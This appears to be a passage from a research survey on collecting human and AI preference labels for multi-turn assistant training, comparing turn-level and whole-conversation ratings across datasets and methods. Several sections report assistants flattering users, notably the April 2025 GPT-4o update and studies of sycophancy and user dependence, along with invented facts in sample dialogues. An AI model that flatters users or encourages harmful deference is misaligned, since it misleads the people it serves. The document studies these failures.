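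Fixed user messages also make clarifying questions pointless. If the assistant asks "country or state?", the next user message does not answer it. This experiment can show how well a model handles its own earlier replies, but it can't reward a reply for getting useful information from the user.

Gao and colleagues left out methods that, like MTPO, need a separate value model, because of the memory required. The two papers therefore don't show which approach works better.

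### Pairs that differ over several turns

A reward model that scores whole conversations has to learn what makes one conversation better than another. If it has seen only pairs that differ in the last reply, it may not know how to weigh a mistake made four turns earlier. In the *MUSIC* paper, Li and colleagues try to supply this evidence without human raters. (MUSIC stands for Multi-Step Instruction Contrast.)

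1. They take a conversation from an existing preference dataset and cut it off at a random turn.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant and continues the conversation in two versions, for up to five turns.
3. In the better version, the assistant answers the user normally.
4. In the worse version, a hidden prompt tells the assistant to replace each request with a similar but different one and answer that instead.
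5. The transcript keeps the user's original message and leaves out the replacement, so the reply looks fluent but misses the point.

If the woman asked how to reach Kazbegi, the worse assistant might describe good places to stay there. How the versions were constructed determines which one counts as better, so nobody has to read them to judge them.

Li and colleagues added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 from Skywork, a preference dataset that mostly contains single exchanges and pairs that differ only in the last turn. They trained two reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, one on the original data and one on the larger set. They tested both on longer conversations, in which an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns and the reward model chose the one to continue from. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the finished conversations and preferred those guided by the model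 trained on the larger set. The gap generally widened as the number of candidates grew.

Accuracy at judging single replies rose from 85.7% to 87.2% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%. Accuracy on ordinary chat questions barely changed, from 91.9% to 91.6%.

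It is less clear that the model learned to judge whole conversations. Every reply after the cut is worse in the rejected version, including the last one, so a reward model could often pick the better conversation by reading only its final exchange. The pairs include no conversations in which the assistant starts badly and recovers, or first asks a question that improves its later replies. In the three-turn test, the reward model also chose among replies to the same history, as ordinary turn-level reward models do.

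The larger dataset could have helped just by being larger. Training a third model on 31,000 extra pairs that differ only in the last turn would have separated the effect of more data from that of spreading the differences over several turns, but Li and colleagues did not do this.

### Training on people's own ratings

In the experiments described so far, no one rated a whole conversation. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a model on such ratings in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*. They used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls between pairs of people, which lasted 31 minutes on average. After each call, the speakers reported how positive or negative they had felt.

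The researchers trained a small reward model to score each utterance so that the scores in a conversation added up to the listener's rating. They then used the reward model to train Llama 2 with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers read the dialogue history and the replies of several models, and marked which models met each of eight criteria, such as showing emotional connection or making sense. The table gives the share of samples that met four of these criteria.

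| Training signal | Emotional connection | Would talk to again | Specific | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 31% | 28% | 77% | 80% |
| Listener's final rating | 21% | 11% | 69% | 69% |
| Listener's facial expression | 23% | 26% | 68% | 90% |
| Both | 40% | 42% | 80% | 81% |

Training on the final rating alone made the model worse on all eight criteria. Lee and colleagues found that its reward model gave nearly the same score to every utterance, so the scores gave reinforcement learning little information about which utterances were better. Each rating covered about 160 turns, counting both speakers, and was the reward model's only evidence about which ones mattered.

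They then gave it a turn-level signal by having a program judge whether the listener looked pleased after each utterance. The model trained on both signals scored higher than the original on six criteria and about the same on the other two. Smiles take no rating time, but they show whether a remark pleased someone, not whether it was true. Each method was trained only once, and because crowdworkers judged the replies one at a time, the study doesn't show whether whole conversations got better.

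A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), replaces the program that reads faces with a language model. It gives o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the transcript and the final rating and asks it to divide the rating among the utterances. On the same collection of calls, 20% of samples from the resulting assistant met the criterion that raters would talk to it again, compared with 16% for the original Llama 2, 2% for plain division of the rating, and 23% for the method based on facial expressions. A language model can therefore supply some of the missing turn-level evidence, but according to the paper, small changes to the prompt can change the rewards considerably. This study also made only one training run per method.

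None of this compares human turn labels with human dialogue labels. A proper test would collect both on the same conversations and train the same assistant on each. No experiment published in 2026 appears to have done so. *InterMT* has human labels of both kinds and reports that modelling turn-level preferences was generally more effective, though that finding is about predicting human preferences, not training an assistant.

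Recent training work mostly uses automatic labels for single replies, which avoids the question of whether people should rate turns or whole conversations. The reward model in *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares one reply with a reference reply to the same conversation history. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) uses automatic scores to pick better and worse spoken replies at each turn, then trains the assistant on the pairs with DPO. *TurnWise* (2026) adds multi-turn pairs to the training data of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. It assumes that a stronger model's reply is better than a weaker one's, for example that GPT-4.1's is better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

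### Labelling cost, simulated users and AI judges

None of these experiments gives raters the same number of hours with each method to produce as many labels as they can. Comparing two conversations with ten assistant replies each means reading 20 replies for one label. Comparing two candidate replies at a random turn in such a conversation means reading an average of 4.5 earlier replies plus the two candidates, or 6.5 in all. If reading takes most of the time, raters could produce about three turn-level labels for each conversation-level label.

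A forked comparison would require nearly as much reading as a comparison of whole conversations. The rater would read 15.5 replies on average, 4.5 shared and 11 in the two continuations. A language model can read all of this cheaply, so experiments with AI judges leave out the main practical argument for turn labels, which is that they require less reading from human raters.

AI judges also remove most of the disagreement that weakens human dialogue labels. In Education Dialogue, Gemini Ultra both labelled the training pairs and judged the final comparisons in the table. It applied the same standard for a good lesson each time, so the labels matched the test far better than ratings from a varied group of people would have.

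Simulated users make forks practical and can supply enough conversations for reinforcement learning. Shani and colleagues trained their models for 50,000 steps, so even one conversation per step would have required 50,000 conversations with a person. A consistent simulated user may be good enough for comparing training algorithms or checking whether a model copes with its own earlier mistakes.

But a simulated user behaves only as its prompt and training allow. *MUSIC* prompts the language model playing the user with "What question would you ask next?" A user who always has another question won't leave in frustration, and may not answer when the assistant asks "country or state?" The researchers also fixed the number of turns in advance, as Gao and colleagues did. Their results are therefore weak evidence of whether an extra turn is worth a real person's time.

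Another limitation is that the simulated students are never tested on what they are taught. The judge's instructions in Education Dialogue call for clear and enthusiastic teaching, with questions and active participation, but don't mention accuracy. In one of the sample lessons that Shani and colleagues print, the teacher lists the Central Powers of the First World War as Germany, Austria-Hungary and "Ottoman Russia". The student asks to slow down, sums up the lesson and later says that he understands it. A real student who learned this would get the answer wrong in an exam.

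## The unit used in large preference collections

Developers who pay for human preference data have mostly bought labels on single replies. In the large collections where raters judge whole conversations, some allow raters to stop after one exchange, and the others have them answer one narrow question about the conversation.

### One label for each reply

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues gathered about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, from roughly 40,000 conversations at about four comparisons each. Later papers give other sizes for the same collection because they count different things. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 338,704 conversations with an average of 2.3 turns. That is about twice the number of comparisons, as it would be if the chosen and rejected versions were counted separately. Unrolling would explain the low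 average, since it turns a conversation with four choices into examples of one, two, three and four turns. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists 118,263, which matches the helpfulness comparisons alone.

The reward model that Bai and colleagues trained on these labels predicted workers' choices slightly better at the first turn than later, and about equally well at every turn after that, which is somewhat reassuring for collecting labels late in a conversation. But the choices were noisy. On about 320 test comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. Some of the disagreement may arise because the researchers were reading chats they had not taken part in.

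Meta used the same kind of label for its open models. In *Llama 2* (2023), annotators chose between two outputs, in conversations that averaged more turns than those in the open datasets of the time. Because a reward model loses accuracy when the assistant's replies change, Meta collected new comparisons with the latest version of the assistant before each round of tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six such rounds, in which the two replies to each prompt came from different models.

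*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, DeepMind's paper on Sparrow, describes an unusual role for raters. A model wrote candidate messages for both the user and the assistant, and the rater picked the best of each. The chosen messages became part of the conversation, so the rater steered it without having a question of their own. In the Georgia conversation, which Georgia the user meant would have been undecided until a rater picked a message that specified it.

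PRISM is the main collection built on ratings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models, mostly about values and controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The highest-scoring model then gave two replies at every later turn, and the participant rated both.

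This design gathers much of its evidence from opening turns. The 8,011 conversations contain 27,172 turns and 68,371 scored replies. Opening turns make up only 29% of all turns, but they account for about 44% of the scores if every later turn had two replies. Later scores are also closer together because both replies come from the same model. A model that loses the opening turn is dropped from the conversation. If one model had replied "country or state?" and another had happened to plan a trip to Tbilisi, the woman would probably have rated the plan higher and never learned how well the first model would have used her answer.

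PRISM's participants also gave feedback on the whole conversation, but as free text averaging 29 words. The scores would be easier to use for training a model than this text. *PRISM-X* (2026) draws on PRISM for experiments in personalizing assistants.

Among recent public sets, the HelpSteer3-Preference data of Wang and colleagues also keeps to the single reply.

### When every candidate is bad

Annotators comparing two replies must choose one even when both fail, as the Savannah and Atlanta plans did at turn 1 of the Georgia conversation. For Llama 3, Meta also let annotators improve the reply they had chosen. The edited reply ranks above the original, which ranks above the rejected reply, so a single judgment can yield three pairs.

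Sparrow's raters could mark all the replies as bad. Training then treats the comparison as though an extra, imaginary reply with a score of 0 had won. Suppose there were four real replies. If each has a score of 0, the reward model gives that outcome a probability of 1 in 5. If each has a score of −2, the probability is

1 / (1 + 4 × e^−2) ≈ 0.65

Training therefore lowers the scores of bad replies. Adding the same amount to every reply's score changes the prediction here, unlike in an ordinary comparison, so the label carries some information about how good the replies are in absolute terms. But it covers only the replies shown and doesn't measure the quality of the earlier conversation.

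### One verdict on a whole conversation

On Chatbot Arena, the public website that Chiang and colleagues describe, a visitor types a message, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes. Visitors who can't decide after the first answers may continue the chat until one model is ahead. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Each vote covers the whole exchange, whatever its length.

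In practice, a vote on Arena usually covers one question and two answers. By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes on conversations that averaged 1.3 turns, so at most about a third of the votes can concern more than one turn. The longer conversations are not a random sample, because visitors are invited to continue when the first answers leave them undecided. Arena therefore offers little evidence about the later turns of conversations in which one model was clearly ahead at the start.

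The format is also awkward for clarifying questions. If one model asked "country or state?" while the other planned a trip to Savannah, the woman could vote at once or reply "the country". Both models would receive her reply, so the model that guessed wrong would be corrected without having asked.

Arena's votes are used mainly to rank models, so nobody has to work out which turn decided a vote. Chiang and colleagues fit one Bradley-Terry score per model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over 3 million votes.

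In Sparrow's second collection, participants judged whole conversations. Each participant received one rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the assistant break it, and then judged on a five-step scale whether the assistant had followed it. DeepMind reduced the answers to "broke" or "followed" and dropped the unsure ones. Participants found violations in 8% of cases for the rule against legal advice and in 41% for the rule against claiming feelings or emotions.

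The Emory study did not include this combination of a narrow yes-or-no question and a whole conversation. One violation at any point determines the answer, so fourteen good replies can't offset a bad one as they would in an average. The label doesn't mark the turn where the violation happened. But a reward model trained on such labels estimates whether a dialogue contains a violation, and a developer could run it after each reply to see where the estimate rises.

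Training Sparrow on preferences alone made its replies much more popular but also made it break more rules when people tried to provoke it. Training on both the preference and rule rewards, with provocative conversations included, gave the fewest violations, and the replies were still much more popular than the untrained baseline's. The DeepMind team suggests that preference training increased violations partly because many preference raters had never done the rule task and may have picked rule-breaking replies without noticing. The preference and rule labels differed in the question raters answered as well as the unit they judged, so the unit may have had little to do with the conflict.

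| Collection | What one label covers | Rating or comparison | Who judges | Typical number of turns | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | One reply | Comparison of two | Participant | About 4 choices per conversation | About 162,000 |
| Sparrow, preferences | One message, from either side | Comparison of two to five | Reader who steers the conversation | Varies | 49,861, plus 23,412 reused from an earlier question-answering project |
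| Sparrow, rules | Whole conversation | Rating, reduced to "broke" or "followed" | Participant | Varies | 27,522 ratings |
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | One reply | Comparison of two, with an editing step for Llama 3 | Participant | More than in open datasets of the time (Llama 2) | New batches for each round of training |
| Chatbot Arena | Whole conversation up to the vote | Comparison of two | Participant | 1.3 | About 240,000 by January 2024, over 3 million by 2025 |
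| PRISM | One reply | Rating from 1 to 100 | Participant | 3.4 | 68,371 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Last reply in a recorded conversation | Comparison of two | Reader | One judged reply after a history of varying length | Over 40,000 comparisons, with three to five annotators each |

### A thumb on one reply

Chat products also collect labels from their own users, most visibly through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each reply. A thumb is a live rating of a single turn on a two-point scale, but the user decides when to give it and may be judging the whole exchange. When the woman in the Georgia conversation discovers that there is no train, the reply on her screen is the packing advice. If she presses thumbs-down there, the product stores a complaint about a good reply. A thumbs-up on the final itinerary could likewise mean that she likes the itinerary or that she is relieved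 the planning is over.

Tencent's *UXBench Pro* selected 1,000 test cases from 71,221 sessions in which users of a large Chinese assistant gave explicit negative feedback. Of these cases, 63.2% had earlier turns (mean 4.7, median 2), and in 39.7% the user had tried to rescue the conversation. A dislike after such an attempt may well concern more than the last reply. Wordiness, misread intentions and unfinished tasks made up 63.8% of the failures, compared with 6.8% for factual errors, though people who don't notice an error have no reason to press the button.

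Language models acting as critics filtered the disliked sessions to remove those where the user's request was ambiguous or unanswerable, or where the reply was not really at fault. They rejected about a third. The critics can be wrong too, but their verdicts suggest that a fair share of thumbs-down marks are weak evidence of a bad reply. Most users in the sample also gave feedback rarely or never.

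### Later messages as labels

Users who never press a rating button often react in words. Shi and colleagues built WildFeedback from such reactions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT.

1. GPT-4 reads each user message and looks for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error.
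2. When a message shows dissatisfaction, the reply that provoked it becomes the rejected reply, and everything before that reply becomes the context.
3. GPT-4 summarizes what the user wanted, judging by the feedback.
4. GPT-4 writes a new reply with this summary in its instructions, and that becomes the preferred reply.

In a second version, a smaller model writes both replies, and the researchers keep only the pairs in which a GPT-4 judge finds that the preferred reply fits the user's wishes better.

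Of 148,715 multi-turn conversations, users expressed dissatisfaction in 13,582 and satisfaction in 5,447, together about 12.8%. The first version produced 20,281 pairs. GPT-4's classification agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. In tests by Shi and colleagues, models they fine-tuned on the pairs matched user preferences better.

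The user supplies only the rejection in each pair. A GPT-4 judge, given the summary of the user's wishes as a checklist, found that the new reply met them better in just over 70% of 500 sampled pairs written by GPT-4 and in about 50% of those written by smaller models. The judge agreed with people 57% of the time, while people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

The label also uses later messages that a live rater would not have seen. In the Georgia conversation, the woman's correction that she meant the country would make the Savannah plan the rejected reply, and GPT-4 would use it to write a plan around Tbilisi as the preferred one. The training context, however, stops at her ambiguous first message. A model trained on this pair without the summary would learn to guess the country, although nothing in the message favours that reading and asking might be better. The double-turn labels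 of Zhang and colleagues avoid this by checking each candidate against several possible users.

Complaints can also arrive late, and a procedure that always assigns them to the latest reply would then assign them to the wrong one, as happens with a misplaced thumbs rating. Complaints that directly follow the faulty reply, such as "make it shorter", don't have this problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

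On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and completed it the next day. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and started restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI published two accounts, which differ in emphasis. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies as a training signal and had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

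The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs data, changes to memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also thought that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable replies, had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made flattery worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

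Thumbs ratings were one suspected cause among several, and OpenAI did not report their separate effect. It still considered them useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Before release, OpenAI's prepared evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery at that stage.

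### Unit, moment or rater

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one reply, but flattery is partly a pattern across replies. A compliment that may be welcome once would grate in every reply. Rating the whole conversation might have caught some of that. But OpenAI's small trial also tracked usage patterns, which reflect more than a single reply, and they showed no clear sign of the problem either.

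Experiments on flattery give stronger reasons to doubt that a larger unit would have been enough. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model in real time. Participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. They were also more willing to use it again, which is a judgment of the model as a whole.

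The timing of the rating request fits OpenAI's first explanation. If an assistant encourages someone to quit a job on impulse, they may be delighted with the conversation that evening but regret quitting a month later. A thumbs-up or a rating at the end of the chat is given too early to reflect that regret, just as Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers could not judge a purchase before seeing its outcome.

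The rater matters too, because the user who rates a flattering reply is the person it flatters. OpenAI's expert testers had less reason to enjoy the compliments and knew the company's written standards for the model's behaviour. But they also spent a lot of time with each new model, so they saw more than a single thumbs rating covers. Their unease therefore can't show whether the rater or the unit made the difference, and neither can the other evidence. The second account adds a cause separate from the label, the weight a developer gives it. The same ratings might have done no harm if the main reward signal had kept its influence.

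In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

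The harm ratings measure only potential harm, because the researchers mostly could not see what users did next. Users who give thumbs ratings may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues consider two explanations for the result, that training on short-term preferences may reward the wrong thing or that many people may sincerely want to defer to an assistant. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for harm.

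Some of these patterns develop over a whole conversation. In one group, the assistant wrote romantic messages for users through 50 to 100 or more exchanges, giving exact wording and advice on when to send them. A rater who saw a single exchange would probably find a competent reply to a request for help, and would need to see the length of the conversation to know how little the user was writing alone. The users had seen the whole conversation, and some who sent messages drafted by the assistant later expressed regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

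## Schemes that collect both turn and dialogue labels

A hybrid scheme collects turn labels and dialogue labels on the same conversations. Smith and colleagues pooled one turn comparison with every five self-chat comparisons, but the labels came from separate conversations. When both kinds of label cover the same conversation, a developer can see where they disagree and use one to interpret the other. Collecting both takes more rating time.

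### A dialogue rating on top of turn ratings

*Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023) describes Dialog Quality Annotation, a workflow in which trained annotators rate both the individual turns and the dialogue as a whole. Amazon's researchers had been rating Alexa's responses one at a time and asking users for the overall rating. They moved both tasks to trained annotators because users find rating requests annoying, and a novice and an expert may rate the same dialogue very differently.

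1. The annotator sees a finished dialogue in full.
2. She rates each response from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent).
3. She rates the user's satisfaction with the whole dialogue from 1 to 5.
4. She answers short questions about the user's goals, how many he completed, how much friction he met, whether the responses made sense, and his mood.

A second annotator also rated about a fifth of the dialogues. The two annotators' ratings were within one point of each other in 79% to 86% of cases, depending on the week.

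An invented example shows why Komma and colleagues wanted a separate judgment of the whole dialogue. A user asks for the score of the Giants game, and the assistant answers about the New York football team. He says he meant the San Francisco baseball team, and the assistant gives that team's last result and next game. The first turn failed, but Komma and colleagues count the dialogue as good because people also misunderstand each other and recover. The Georgia conversation starts similarly.

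The team collected 3,569 dialogues from ten features of its platform and trained a model to separate poor dialogues (rated 1 to 3) from good ones (4 or 5). Its inputs were the text of the dialogue and an older model's estimates of the chance that each turn failed. For comparison, the researchers used four simple formulas to convert those estimates into a verdict on the whole dialogue. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of flagged dialogues that were poor with the share of poor dialogues that were flagged.

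| How the method reaches its verdict | Ten known features (714 dialogues) | A new feature, shopping questions (105 dialogues) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the turns | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Average with more weight on later turns | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Last turn only | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Poor if the average or the last turn is poor | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Model trained on dialogue ratings | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The trained model found 83% of the poor dialogues, against 73% for the best formula, and raised slightly more false alarms. Some of the model's lead may come from calibration, because every formula used a cut-off of 0.5 and the best cut-off varied between features. But the model also led on a measure that needs no cut-off, the chance of ranking a poor dialogue as worse than a good one. It scored 0.79 against the best formula's 0.76 on dialogues of up to three turns, and 0.84 against 0.69 on dialogues of seven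 turns or more, though only 30 dialogues were that long.

Komma and colleagues attribute part of the lead to "fatal turns", single failures that spoil a dialogue. In one of their invented examples, a user asks what is in his package and the assistant cannot access the information, but the turns before and after go well. The older model puts the three turns' chances of failure at 0.05, 0.75 and 0.01. Every formula in the comparison passes the dialogue, because the average is 0.27 and the last turn is rated almost certain to have succeeded. The comparison did not include a formula that used the worst turn, which would have caught the failure. That formula would make other errors, though. When a user asks the price of milk and then the price of organic milk, the older model gives the first answer a 0.90 chance of failure, even though it is correct, because the next request resembles a repeated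 question.

The experiment shows that dialogue ratings add something to automatic estimates of turn quality. It doesn't show what the annotators' own turn ratings add, since the model did not use them. The test also measured agreement with annotators who were guessing how satisfied the user had been, which outside readers often do badly. The annotators' overall rating correlated at 0.86 with how many goals the user completed and at 0.45 with the user's mood. One person answered all these questions in one sitting, so a single impression may explain some of the 0.86 correlation.

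### Preferences at both levels

*InterMT*, from Peking University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, collects both turn and dialogue labels for training. Its conversations mix text and images, and language models wrote both sides. The models started from 15,604 opening questions and wrote several follow-up questions and several answers at each step, producing a tree of possible conversations for each opening question. After filtering, about 52,600 conversations remained, 42% of them with five or more turns.

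Thirty full-time annotators worked through the conversations in a fixed order. They scored each turn from 0 to 3 on four qualities: whether the text matches the images, how good the images look, whether the turn fits the conversation so far, and how well the text reads. They also chose the better of two turns. Then they scored the whole conversation on five qualities, including context awareness, completeness and whether the assistant took the crucial steps in a sensible order, and chose the better of two conversations. The dataset has 32,459 preference annotations across turns and conversations.

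Annotators agreed 83% to 86% of the time on the turn qualities and 81% to 84% on the conversation qualities. These figures are not corrected for chance. The researchers asked annotators for written reasons and say that this raised agreement by 5 to 10 points, but their table, which covers three of the qualities, shows gains of 1.7 to 4.6 points.

The team then trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL as judges to predict people's choices. Training on turn preferences worked better than training on conversation preferences. Judges trained on either kind of preference could also predict the other, and transfer from conversations to turns was consistently easier than the reverse. The released judge agrees with people 75% of the time.

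These two findings seem to conflict, since the labels that were harder to learn from transferred better. The researchers suggest that a preference about a whole conversation is stable because it reflects what the user wants overall, while a preference about a turn depends on the moment. A simpler possibility is that choices between turns are easier to predict. Any judge would then score higher when tested on turns, whichever labels it had learned from, which would explain both findings. Human agreement was slightly higher on turns, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

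The annotation order may also have made transfer easier. *InterMT*'s annotators scored each conversation based on the scores they had just given its turns, so the two kinds of label were not independent.

In another experiment, judges trained on the first few turns of conversations predicted preferences about later turns. They were more accurate when training covered more turns and less accurate when the predicted turn was further away. Labels on the opening turns can therefore replace some labels on later turns, mainly the nearest ones.

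### AI raters at both levels

Human labels are expensive, so *InterMT* also tested six language models as annotators, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model labeled with and without giving reasons. The table shows the range of the averages across models.

| Measure | Turns | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score as a person | 61–67% | 51–57% |
| The same, without the question of whether images and text match across the conversation | 61–67% | 61–65% |
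| Correlation with people's scores | 0.18–0.24 | 0.09–0.19 |
| Chose the same winner as people | 50–54% | 51–55% |

In the top row, the models gave the same score as people 64% of the time for turns and 53% for conversations, averaged over all models. Nearly all of that gap comes from one of the five conversation qualities, the match between images and text over the whole conversation. Without that quality, the average for conversations is also 64%. On that quality, the models agreed with people only 5% to 30% of the time, and random guessing on a four-point scale would agree 25% of the time. The models and the annotators were probably using the scale differently.

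The correlations are still higher for turns, but they are weak at both levels. A model that gives the most common score every time can often match people's scores, and the researchers suspect that the models did something like this. When the models chose between two turns or two conversations, they did little better than chance. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

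### How far the InterMT findings reach

The participants in *InterMT* conversations had no real needs. A model playing the woman in the Georgia conversation would never have searched for a timetable, so the train might have gone unnoticed. *InterMT* also filtered out conversations with irrelevant images or follow-up questions that strayed too far. The filtering probably left fewer conversations that fail gradually, where dialogue labels should be most useful, and so made it harder to learn from conversation preferences.

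Two of the four turn qualities and two of the five conversation qualities concern images. A mismatched picture is visible in the turn that contains it, which favours turn labels, as an insult does in a test of toxicity. The researchers tested their judges on a tenth of their own data because no outside test set existed, and they kept the opening questions in that tenth separate from those used in training. The results are reasonable evidence about other image-and-text conversations built in the same way, but weak evidence about text chats between assistants and real people.

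### One loss with a weight on each part

The most direct way to train on both labels is to add their losses:

L = λ × L_dialogue + (1 − λ) × L_turn

A weight λ of 1 ignores the turn labels and a weight of 0 ignores the dialogue labels. A developer can try several values or let the training find one, as Bodigutla and colleagues did when they predicted experts' turn ratings and users' dialogue ratings with one network. Their loss was

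L = L_turn / 2σ_t² + L_dialogue / 2σ_d² + ln σ_t + ln σ_d

The network learns σ_t and σ_d. Increasing them shrinks the first two terms but increases the logarithms. The sum is smallest when σ_t² equals the average squared error on the turn ratings and σ_d² equals the average squared error on the dialogue ratings. In effect, the formula divides each error by its typical size, so the label that is harder to predict gets less weight.

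The ratio σ_d²/σ_t² was 1.2, so an error on a turn rating counted 1.2 times as much as an error of the same size on a dialogue rating. Bodigutla and colleagues took this to mean that users' ratings are noisier than experts'. It could also mean that a user's overall opinion is harder to infer from a transcript, even when she reports it carefully. This ratio is close to equal weighting, and they didn't test a version with fixed equal weights, so their comparison doesn't show whether learning the weight helped. Weighting by difficulty also ignores importance. Faulty medical claims may be hard to predict, but a developer would not want them to count for less for that reason.

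Adding losses works for comparisons too. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent without a reward model, using one formula for comparisons of single actions and of whole sequences. Write π(A) for the probability that the agent produces A. The formula gives the chance that a rater prefers A to B as

π(A)^α / (π(A)^α + π(B)^α)

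where α sets how strongly a difference in probability affects the choice. For a single turn, π(A) is the probability of one reply. For a conversation, it is the product of the probabilities of all the assistant's replies, each given what came before.

Because the probabilities multiply, one comparison of conversations pushes equally hard to make every reply in the winner more likely. If the Georgia conversation won, training would reinforce the made-up train as much as the minibus directions. Adding turn comparisons to the same loss can counteract this at turns where raters preferred a different reply. Khorasani and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks and a grid world, so its effect on conversations is unknown.

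### Turn scores that add up to the dialogue score

A developer can also require the turn scores to agree with the dialogue score. In the Georgia conversation, the woman's live ratings of 2, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 5 total 24, but they should total 18 if her overall rating of 3 is the average of the six turns. Subtracting 1 from each rating, which gives 1, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 4, corrects the total with the smallest sum of squared changes.

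That correction lowers the mark for the packing advice because of a mistake in another turn. The developer can do better by knowing which marks are less reliable. Suppose live marks for factual claims have an error variance four times that of the others, and turn 3, about the train, has the only such mark here. The best correction then takes about 2.7 points from turn 3 and 0.7 from each other turn, giving 1.3, 4.3, 2.3, 3.3, 2.3 and 4.3. The dialogue label now lowers the right turn most, but only because the developer knew in advance that live marks for factual claims were less reliable.

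The constraint also assumes that people judge a whole dialogue by averaging over its turns. If raters give failures extra weight, or remember the end best, a strict constraint makes the scores of individual turns reflect these habits. A softer version penalizes the gap between the total and the dialogue score without requiring it to be zero.

Lee and colleagues used the soft version to spread a listener's rating of a video call over its utterances, with the listener's facial expressions as a second signal. Adding the expressions barely affected how well the totals fitted the ratings, with a squared error of 177 compared with 172 without them. Always guessing the average rating gives an error of 245, so most of the variation between calls remained unexplained either way. Adding the expressions did widen the gap in average score between utterances that pleased the listener and those that did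 not, from 0.007 to 0.063.

The rule is even looser in *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*, where a language model divides up the rating and only its prompt requires the scores to add up to that rating.

### Turn labels only where they are needed

The cheapest way to collect both kinds of label is to rate every conversation as a whole and then label individual turns in some of them. A developer can choose conversations with poor ratings, to find the fault, or conversations on which two raters disagree. Turn labels on disputed conversations can show whether one rater overlooked something, such as the missing railway, or whether both saw it and disagreed about how much it mattered.

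Collecting turn labels only on poorly rated conversations overstates how often the assistant's replies have faults. Suppose 20 of 100 equally long conversations are poor, with faults in 30% of their replies, and the other 80 have faults in 5%. The true rate is 10%, but the estimate would be 30%. The developer can correct this by also labelling a random sample of the other conversations and giving them more weight. If the developer labels 15 of the 20 poor conversations and 5 of the other 80, each of those 5 stands for 16 conversations, so one unusual conversation can shift the estimate a lot. Choosing by dialogue rating also misses pleasant conversations that contain a serious error nobody noticed.

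The Emory study's median times, 2.8 minutes for dialogue ratings and 19.9 minutes for turn ratings, give a rough estimate of the time needed to label 100 existing conversations of about 15 replies each, with eight qualities per label.

| Plan | Rater time |
|---|---|
| Dialogue ratings on all 100, turn ratings on 20 | 280 + 398 = 678 minutes (11.3 hours) |
| Two dialogue ratings on all 100, turn ratings on 20 | 560 + 398 = 958 minutes (16.0 hours) |
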